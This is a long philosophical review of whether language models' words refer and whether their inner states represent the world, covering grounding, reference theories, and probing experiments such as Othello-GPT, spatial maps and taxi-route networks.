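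The afternoon state is a good candidate for a representation. It carries information about the lever and guides the agent's choice. If someone secretly changed the lever at noon, the state would lead the agent to bet wrong. On a teleosemantic theory, this would be misrepresentation, as long as the agent had acquired the state through learning or selection because it tracked the lever.

But the state could be much less than a model. Two memory states are enough for the afternoon bet, and we could read them as the instructions "bet low" and "bet high" instead of as descriptions of the lever. Nayebi proves that when some states are hidden, we can't in general infer how probable an event is from even perfect choices between it and its opposite, because the agent may need to register only which is more likely. To recover the probability, we would have to offer the agent the same bet at many odds.

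Yamin and colleagues show how to recover an environment's local transition probabilities from an agent's memory. They assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals. This assumption doesn't follow from the agent's success at its ordinary goals.

Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical agent could store a separate answer for every one. An agent that could handle most of them would presumably have to reuse information for many purposes, rather than follow a separate instruction for each bet. If a state recorded how often the lever produces a reward, and helped the agent to bet, plan a route and decide when to give up, it would be hard to describe that state as a mere instruction. The theorems don't prove that capable agents have such states, so researchers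 have to look for them inside particular systems.

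## Can a system trained on text refer to things outside the text?

Unlike an agent that can watch the lever it bets on, a language model trained only on text receives only words, so it is unclear how anything in the model could be about the things those words describe.

Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese faces a similar problem. Each entry explains one unfamiliar word by means of others, so the definitions lead only to more words. Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990, and philosophers call it the symbol grounding problem. Millière and Buckner explain that a language model seems to be in the same position, since it can learn which words tend to follow which without connecting any of them to the world. Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus that learns English from intercepted messages, conclude that such a system can't learn meaning.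 A simple version of the argument is:

1. Training on text gives a model only form, meaning the shapes and order of symbols.
2. Form doesn't determine what symbols refer to.
3. So the model's words don't refer to anything.

A model's words might refer to things even if the premises show that the model can't *learn* what they refer to. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. An Egyptologist can still read the copy. If the text is about a pharaoh, the signs on the copy refer to the pharaoh, even though the copier is thinking about shapes and understands nothing of the text. We therefore have to ask separately whether a language model's words refer, whether its inner states do, and whether it understands what it writes.

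### Names and their histories

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. If so, a model would need a description that identifies Barack Obama before it could refer to him by name. Saul Kripke argued in lectures published in 1980 that referring to someone by name requires much less.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts one of Saul Kripke's arguments. Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel.

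On Kripke's account, someone first gives a thing its name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, and couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, can refer to Feynman because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Hilary Putnam added that people often rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

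Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. People used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, so those words aren't bare forms. If a model learned from the sentence Luke read and then wrote that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, its word "Peano" might refer to Peano just as Luke's does. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not have referred to anyone.

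They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to write normally, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

This is a good reply to the argument from form, but it doesn't prove that a model's words refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that it does. The model may not belong to the community whose words it uses. Even if it does, the chain makes its words about things only in the derived way that a sentence in a guidebook is. Referring in this way also doesn't show competence, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

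### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. If language models have no intentions, they may be unable to pick up a name's reference from other speakers in this way.

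Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, because young children refer successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model could have even this simple intention.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they can refer without them. People are free to give an old name a new use, so a speaker has to intend to keep the existing one. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because its makers built it to keep using words as its training text does. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial and objects, among other things, that models process words very differently from people and can't see a red beach ball. Koch replies, in *What does it take to establish reference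 in LLMs?*, that the argument concerns which practice the model continues, not how it does so, and that people often refer to things they couldn't recognise.

Koch's answer works for ordinary uses of familiar names. But a user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark, and the chatbot will use it that way for the rest of the conversation. The conversation and the model's response to it, rather than the general design, must then settle which practice the model is continuing.

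Others avoid the requirement. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp argues that even mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference, as when a person says a name involuntarily. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare a model to a photocopier. If a loose page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet.

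Unlike photocopiers, language models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word refers because it is a copy, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because it came about by chance. A program that takes a real sentence and swaps the names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald think language models similarly preserve intelligibility, since a model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

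### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison with photocopiers. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a case that is harder for the comparison, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names one of its parts. No earlier text could have referred to that part, because it didn't exist yet.

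Perhaps the new name gets its reference from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But a model without such training could probably invent names too.
- The model's makers, whose general intentions might cover new cases, as a thermometer's makers intend it to report temperatures nobody has thought of. But if another team built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if its words then meant nothing.
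- The user who asked for the name. But a random process could have produced the same request.
- The reader. They find this the most promising, but a reader could equally well understand a sentence that the wind had made in sand.

They suggest instead that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. On an interpretation theory like Dennett's, the model would have this intention if attributing it explained how the model answers further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude that anyone who gives such theories some credence should count the new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

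Kripke's account allows another explanation, since a description can also introduce a name. "Committee of Public Safety" already refers to something, so the surrounding text might be enough to pick out who "Marion Starlight" is. But Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the same reaction. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something beyond the description must explain why. The obvious candidate is whatever state would lead the model to answer "Arras" when asked where Marion Starlight was born. So it is hard to explain what new names refer to without considering what is inside the model, which is not the case for borrowed names.

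### The case that the outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Her statement still seems false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. A speaker's intention also determines what many other words mean, such as "she" and "tall".

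Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker must somehow pick out the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the sounds don't determine which one someone is speaking.

They don't require the speaker to think about any of this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the first leads her to say "bat", she intends the animal. They argue that a language model has nothing similar. It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever kind of bat is meant. Its tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units. The same kind of network can process sequences of amino acids, and they think nothing in its vectors shows whether it is processing proteins or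 English. It learns from training only which tokens are likely to follow others.

The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network, because each layer then adjusts it to the surrounding text. The word therefore produces different states in a passage about caves than in one about cricket, and these states affect what the model writes next. This resembles what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. However, Sita can have the animal in mind when nothing in the conversation suggests it, whereas a model's state may leave both readings open if the text does. That would make some of the model's sentences indeterminate, but it wouldn't make all of them meaningless.

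The fact that a model was trained to predict tokens does not imply that it can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy" because it mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea adds that people have intentions even though a description of their firing neurons would not include any.

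Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the comparison with photocopiers. Suppose a community speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English in the same patterns but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the example changes only what the words mean, and speakers of English* could still understand both the training text and what the model writes. A photocopier would also make the same copy in either community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are normally meaningful. Oscar's brain would likewise be the same if his word "water" referred to XYZ.

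On one account, language models are useful because readers give their output an "ersatz" meaning, as if a competent speaker had written it. If a chatbot outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false.

Pepp's more moderate view, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, is that human utterances get meaning both from what the speaker intends and from the language, while a model's outputs get meaning only from the language. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of the meanings available in English applies, but it doesn't show that English contributes nothing without such an intention.

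### Meaning from the connections between words

Piantadosi and Hill answer the grounding problem by arguing that a concept's meaning arises from its role, meaning its connections to other concepts, rather than from reference. People reveal these connections whenever they write, so text is rich evidence of them. Piantadosi and Hill take the performance of language models to suggest that the models are learning these connections.

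Millière and Buckner doubt that learned correlations between tokens amount to inferences. A person making an inference follows a rule that makes some steps correct and others mistaken, whereas a model might only imitate the result. A text-only model also lacks, in any straightforward sense, the links to the senses and behaviour that Block included in his version of the theory.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the theory even for "and", the word it seems to suit best. Suppose a model always treats "A and B" as true when both parts are true and as false otherwise. An electrical circuit that lights a lamp only when two switches are closed has the same pattern, but it doesn't express the concept of conjunction. The pattern concerns conjunction only if the parts it connects are statements that can be true or false.

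This is right about the circuit, but it counts against the model only if the model's sentences have no content, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer from its lack of intentions. If the sentences get their content from human use, then the model's "and" does connect statements. So causal chains and conceptual roles may work better together. The chain connects "water" to a particular liquid, and the role covers what someone can do with the word, such as inferring that a glass of water is wet. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model should in principle be able to learn connections between words, since it specialises in these.

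### What training selects for

A model's inner states might not represent the world even if its words refer to things in the world. Text is a product of people's dealings with the world, so a state that varies with the text can carry information about the world that the model can use. On teleosemantic theories, a state must also have the *function* of tracking something in the world in order to represent it.

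Patrick Butlin, according to Millière and Buckner, doubts that predicting the next word can give a model's internal states the function of representing things outside the text. For example, it is a popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that only has to predict text does best with a state that tracks what people write about the wall, whether or not it is true. The function of that state would concern language, like the function of a state that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural.

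Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that models usually undergo further training. When people rate a model's answers for factual accuracy, training favours inner states that help the model answer accurately. A state that tracks what is actually visible from the Moon then helps more than one that tracks the myth, so it can acquire the function of tracking a fact about the world.

If they are right, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A text-only model could represent it after the right kind of training, while a model connected to a camera might not if it was trained only to predict patterns in the images.

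Lederman and Mahowald object that models without such training already seem to produce meaningful text. This is a good reason to think that a model's *words* can refer to things without that training, but its inner states may still need a certain history to do so.

The frog's problem is harder to solve. Raters reward answers they believe, so training might select for tracking their opinions rather than the facts. If the raters all believe the myth about the wall, they will reward the model for repeating it. Some training avoids this by checking the answers themselves, for example by running a program the model wrote to see whether it works. But then the state's function might concern only programs. The argument shows how a model's states could come to be about the world, but not how many of them are or exactly what they are about.

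### Giving and asking for reasons

Philosophers who follow Robert Brandom think all these routes miss what makes words meaningful. *Asymmetric Communication* relies on Brandom's account of how people give and assess reasons. Someone who says the train leaves at noon takes on a commitment. Others can ask how the speaker knows, draw conclusions from the claim, and hold the speaker responsible if it is wrong. They keep track of what each person is committed to and entitled to say. On this view, words and inner states represent things only because of their roles in this practice.

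According to the paper, even a machine with a rich inner model of the world would not be a participant in this practice. Engineers could design it to ignore irrelevant details when it predicts what will happen next, but they would set the goals that determine what counts as relevant. If a chatbot gives a passenger the wrong departure time, the passenger can judge the answer wrong, and the people who deployed the chatbot are accountable for the error. More capable models make this difference easier to forget but do not remove it. No test of behaviour could show that a model had become a participant, because participation depends on its standing among others. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such standing.

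This doesn't show that a model's words fail to refer, since people use and assess those words when they give and ask for reasons. It would show that the model's inner states don't represent anything by themselves only if all representation depends on giving reasons. But then a bird's record of where it buried its seeds wouldn't represent those places either, because birds don't ask one another for reasons. Anyone who explains the bird's behaviour by its representations has good reason to reject that claim.

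The argument is more persuasive about understanding. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton accepts that models don't take responsibility for their claims, but distinguishes this from being sensitive to norms. A model that corrects an answer when someone points out a mistake is sensitive to a norm, and Leighton counts this as genuine participation in language, though not as responsible agency. Whether this sensitivity could also be enough for understanding depends on why responsibility should matter. A castaway alone on an island answers to nobody but still seems to understand the tides. A follower of Brandom can reply that the castaway learned to reason among other people. But if that history is enough, it is no longer obvious why a machine must have a current standing in the community, and a model also learns from people's writing and corrections.

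## What have experiments found inside language models?

Researchers can test whether a network has internal states that track a game board or a city's streets, and whether the network uses those states. Many of the clearest tests use small networks trained on a single subject, because researchers then know exactly what there is to represent.

### How to test for a representation

Suppose a network translates between English and French, and we suspect that some of its activations represent the language of the input. We can test this in four steps:

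1. We record the activations for many sentences and train a probe to work out from them which language each sentence was in. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about the language.
2. We change the activations for an English sentence until the probe reads "French", while disturbing everything else as little as possible.
3. We see whether the network now treats the English sentence as French. If it does, it uses the information.
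4. We look at the network's own mistakes and check whether the probe gives a wrong reading in those cases. If it does, we can explain the mistakes by saying that the network misrepresented the language.

The first step tests the information condition, and the second and third together test the use condition. The fourth tests whether the state can be wrong in a way that causes the network to make errors.

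Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes what can go wrong with these tests. A powerful probe might extract something that the network couldn't, so researchers prefer simple probes. A probe may also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the one researchers are looking for. For example, probes that separated true from false statements inside one Llama model did far worse on negated versions of the statements. An intervention may have no effect because the network has a backup mechanism that does the same job, and one that does have an effect may have changed several features at once. Researchers can check for the second problem by testing whether probes for other features still give the same readings.

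One of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for a representation is that it can misrepresent, but Yetman doesn't think this is necessary. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with it, which is a good reason not to expect every inaccurate representation to cause a mistake. But the map still misrepresents the side streets, even if nobody drives on them.

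None of the four steps shows what makes a reading wrong. Researchers call a reading wrong because it doesn't match a label they chose, and several labels may fit the results equally well, as with the frog's state.

On a modest notion of representation, a state represents something if it meets the information and use conditions and can be wrong. One stricter notion also requires the state to belong to a coherent model of its subject, which the system can apply to new tasks. Another, Wu's, requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation. Experiments can test for coherence, but these four steps can't show whether a system meets Wu's requirement.

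### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, without any rules, colours or picture of a board.

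After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This version predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

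Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which would be surprising if the model were only recalling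 patterns from its training games.

The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong feature, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered. The model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so both contain the same information, but only one is in a form that the model can easily use. The researchers could now flip a square simply by adding a vector to the activations at each layer:

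x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original list of activations, d is the direction the probe associates with, for example, "mine", and α sets the size of the change. The intervention left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it.

On the modest notion, this is very good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. The intervention even produces something like a misrepresentation, since the altered state marks a disc as "mine" when it is "yours", and the model then predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. But the board is abstract. As in chess played by post, the position exists whether or not anyone sets out the pieces. So the experiment shows that a network can infer the position from a list of moves, but not that it can represent physical things.

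*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with several kinds of language model. In some cases, the researchers could match a model's states to positions on the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

Other findings suggest that Othello-GPT works in a less orderly way than this. Nanda and colleagues noticed that in the second half of a game, the model often finds the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Flipping a square still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

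In 2024, researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the model concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence of a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. On the modest notion of representation, the number of rules that update the record of the board doesn't matter, as long as the model uses the record. It matters more if representing the board requires a unified grasp of how the game works.

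### Maps of places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama 2, a family of general language models from Meta. To test whether the models represent where real places are, they gave them the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when news headlines were published.

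They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values explained by the predictions. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

A probe could predict locations using geography it learned in training rather than geography represented in the model. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies, and then put every French place in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. They scored each place by the proportion of other places whose predicted location was closer to its true position than its own prediction was. This proportion was about 7% in the ordinary test and 16% when the country was left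 out, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes generally put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot.

Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features in its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into ours. They also found individual neurons that respond to location or date, and report that basic interventions on these neurons suggest the model uses them. The evidence that the model contains geographical information is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it uses that information. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such maps are ingredients of a world model and do not model how things cause one another.

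Unlike the Othello board, these maps match real places. But the model learned about those places from text, so its states may track only what people write, as with the myth about the Great Wall of China.

### Streets that cannot exist

A probe can find the current location on a route in a model's internal state even if the model has no coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks trained on the shortest routes and others on random ones.

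The networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were possible, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest. Probes could identify the current intersection 91% of the time for that network and 99% for the random-route network.

But it can be easy to make legal moves without keeping track of anything. Imagine a game with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. We may have to look many moves ahead to find out whether two positions differ.

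Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network scored 10% on this test and the random-route network 50%. If two routes lead to different situations, the continuations the network allows should differ. The shortest-route network reflected only 20% of these differences, while the random-route network reflected nearly all of them.

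The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the random-route network's directions implied. They added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for the directions. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map.

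These faults mattered when the researchers forced the networks to make detours. With random detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 8%. But 97% of the random-route network's routes were still valid with detours at half of all turns. This network's implied map was the one with the impossible streets, so a system can find its way reliably even if its directions don't fit any possible city.

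The location probe shows that the activations carry information about where the taxi is, but the researchers didn't change that information to see whether the route changed. So even on the modest notion, the evidence for representation is less complete than for Othello-GPT. On the notion that requires a coherent model, the networks fail, because they can make different predictions for the same place depending on how the taxi got there.

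In the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. Random games and random routes produce more coherent models, perhaps because they cover more of the possibilities than expert play or efficient driving does.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained their motion and applied to many other things. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

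They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its other predictions were poor. Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The search never recovered this law from the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

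This comparison may be slightly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around its sun hardly does, so positions alone reveal little about the force's strength. But this doesn't explain why the network failed in our own solar system, where it had some of the true forces to learn from. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain it either, since the network trained on 20 billion tokens. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the cause unclear and investigates it.

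Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained to predict Othello moves. They randomly assigned each board position a 0 or a 1, trained the network on a few examples, and looked at its guesses for the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after learning the same small tasks, so the Othello training hadn't made the network rely more on the board when learning something new.

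The researchers found that the networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The network seemed to represent only as much of the board as its original task required.

These results don't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT. Those interventions tested whether a trained model uses its record of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does when it learns something new. A state can meet the modest conditions for one task without the network being able to use it for others, just as a person might know a route home by heart but be unable to use that knowledge to draw a map. On the more demanding notion, the orbit network doesn't represent Newton's laws, although it could still have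 states that represent where the planets are.

### Possible and impossible events

Most of these experiments used artificial subject matter, but *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary sentences about cooling a drink with ice (likely), snow (unlikely), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsense). It tested whether language models have inner states that separate these categories.

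They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. For each pair of sentences, such as "snow" and "fire", they recorded the activations r₊ and r₋ at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged the differences over many pairs:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Researchers found a direction in a language model's activations that separates two categories of events, such as unlikely and impossible ones. To classify two new sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along this direction. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even for categories as close as these, where guessing would give 50%.

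The directions found by Lepori and colleagues seem to measure more than how probable a model finds a sentence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), who wrote the main set of sentences, had found in *Shades of Zero* that the average probabilities models give to the four kinds of sentence already fall in the expected order. But in models with at least two billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the directions did as well as sentence probability or better. One test used sentences designed to mislead, such as one in which a microscope funds scientific research. "Microscope" fits the topic better than "traveller", although only a traveller could fund anything. The directions worked on such sentences, while sentence probability consistently failed.

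The directions also fit people's uncertainty. Only 5% of participants thought it was possible to clean a cloud. A simple statistical model based on Gemma 2's inner states predicted 9%, while one based on sentence probability predicted 57%. Staying awake for five days seemed possible to 53% of participants, and the model based on inner states predicted 67%.

To test whether the models use these states, the researchers added the directions to the activations of two small models as they completed 30 sentences. Gemma 2 normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When the researchers pushed it towards impossible events, it produced "new song" and "video game". As intended, the completions became less probable as the researchers pushed from unlikely to impossible to nonsensical. But a clumsy intervention could also make a model's output less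 probable, and some of the completions were fragments. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

On the modest notion, there is good evidence that the models carry information about these categories and some evidence that they use it. It is harder to tell whether the states are about what can happen or what people think can happen, because people are usually right about drinks and clouds. Physical events that most people misjudge would be a better test. Lepori told Brown University that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". Encoding those constraints would be closer to the demanding notion, but a model could sort events correctly without representing the causes that make some of them impossible. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters, while Brown University says today's have over a trillion, so these results may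 not describe the systems people now use.

### Could it all be look-up?

Yetman concludes from experiments like these that representations drive at least some of what language models do. The main alternative, in Yetman's view, is that a model looks up its answers, as Blockhead does. Othello-GPT's success without the C5 games counts against this, and so does an experiment on colours by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then changed the pairings systematically, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%, although it was unlikely to have come across these pairings before. When they shuffled the names at random,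 its score fell to 13%.

Yetman doesn't think that good performance on new cases proves that a system has representations. Suppose Maha drives to her children's school from a new starting point. If she gets there, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. To find out, we have to look at how she chose her route, which is why Yetman relies on probes and interventions as well as behaviour.

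A critic could say that a language model uses a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. For example, a translation program that had never encountered the word "kitty" might match it with "kitten", because the two share several pairs of letters, and translate it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program already represents features of its input and compares new words with them. This reply works well if the aim is only to show that the program has representations. But the program represents spelling rather than cats, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

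## What does each account of understanding imply for artificial systems?

If a language model's states turned out to represent only features of text, some accounts would imply that it understands nothing about the world, while on others the verdict would stay the same. The accounts also differ on whether it matters how a system was trained and what it can act on. Four kinds of system bring out these differences:

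- A text predictor has learned only to continue text.
- A chatbot is a text predictor that developers have trained further on people's judgments of its answers.
- An agent is a chatbot that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and respond to the results.
- A robot, for present purposes, is a machine with a body that a language model controls. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention Google's PaLM-E, which can pick out a bag of potato chips on a counter when someone asks for it in writing.

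The table assumes that each system does its usual work well.

| What understanding requires | Text predictor | Chatbot | Agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to succeed in new cases | Yes, in some subjects, though it may not show it | Yes, where it copes with varied questions | Yes, for more kinds of task | Yes, for what it does reliably |
| The right inner model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
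| An inner model with the function of tracking the world | Doubtful | Yes, where raters rewarded accuracy | Yes, where training rewarded real results | Yes, where training rewarded success with objects |
| Beliefs that best explain its behaviour | Doubtful | Perhaps, if its answers are stable | Yes, at least within one task | Yes, if it acts flexibly |
| Standing among people who give and assess reasons | No | No | No | No |
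| A stake in its own survival | No | No | No | Not unless it maintains itself as organisms do |
| Conscious experience | Only if conscious | Only if conscious | Only if conscious | Only if conscious |

The text predictor is a difficult case for ability-based accounts because they have to distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't display it on request. If someone types a question, the predictor may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Millière and Buckner describe such a model as highly capable but hardly useful, because it can't reliably follow instructions.

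On model-based accounts, the answer is the same for all four systems because only inner structure matters. Connecting a chatbot to a browser changes what it can do but not its weights, so it may understand more on an ability-based account but no more on a model-based one. Someone could also say that the chatbot and the browser understand something together. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate claim about a "distributed system", in which the understanding needn't belong to any one part. Defenders of the systems reply made the same kind of claim about Searle's room.

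The verdicts about tracking the world depend on what training selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein would dispute the "doubtful" verdict for the text predictor. They argue that a model can predict a physics textbook better if it tracks some physics, so training on prediction alone could select for states about the world. This is plausible where texts are accurate, but less so where they repeat popular myths like the one about the Great Wall of China.

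Feedback during use is different from feedback during training. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the mistake has responded to something outside the text. But the correction usually leaves its weights unchanged, so it doesn't select for any inner state, whereas training the agent on whether its programs worked would. Similarly, the case for saying that a robot represents cups is weaker if it learned only to copy recorded movements than if its training depended on grasping them.

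### Theorems about things that have no effects

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. Neither conjecture had a known proof that the systems could have looked up.

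The theorems are about functions and other abstract objects, which can't cause states in a machine or in a mathematician. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for human knowledge of mathematics in 1973. If understanding always required states with causal links to their objects, nobody would understand any mathematics.

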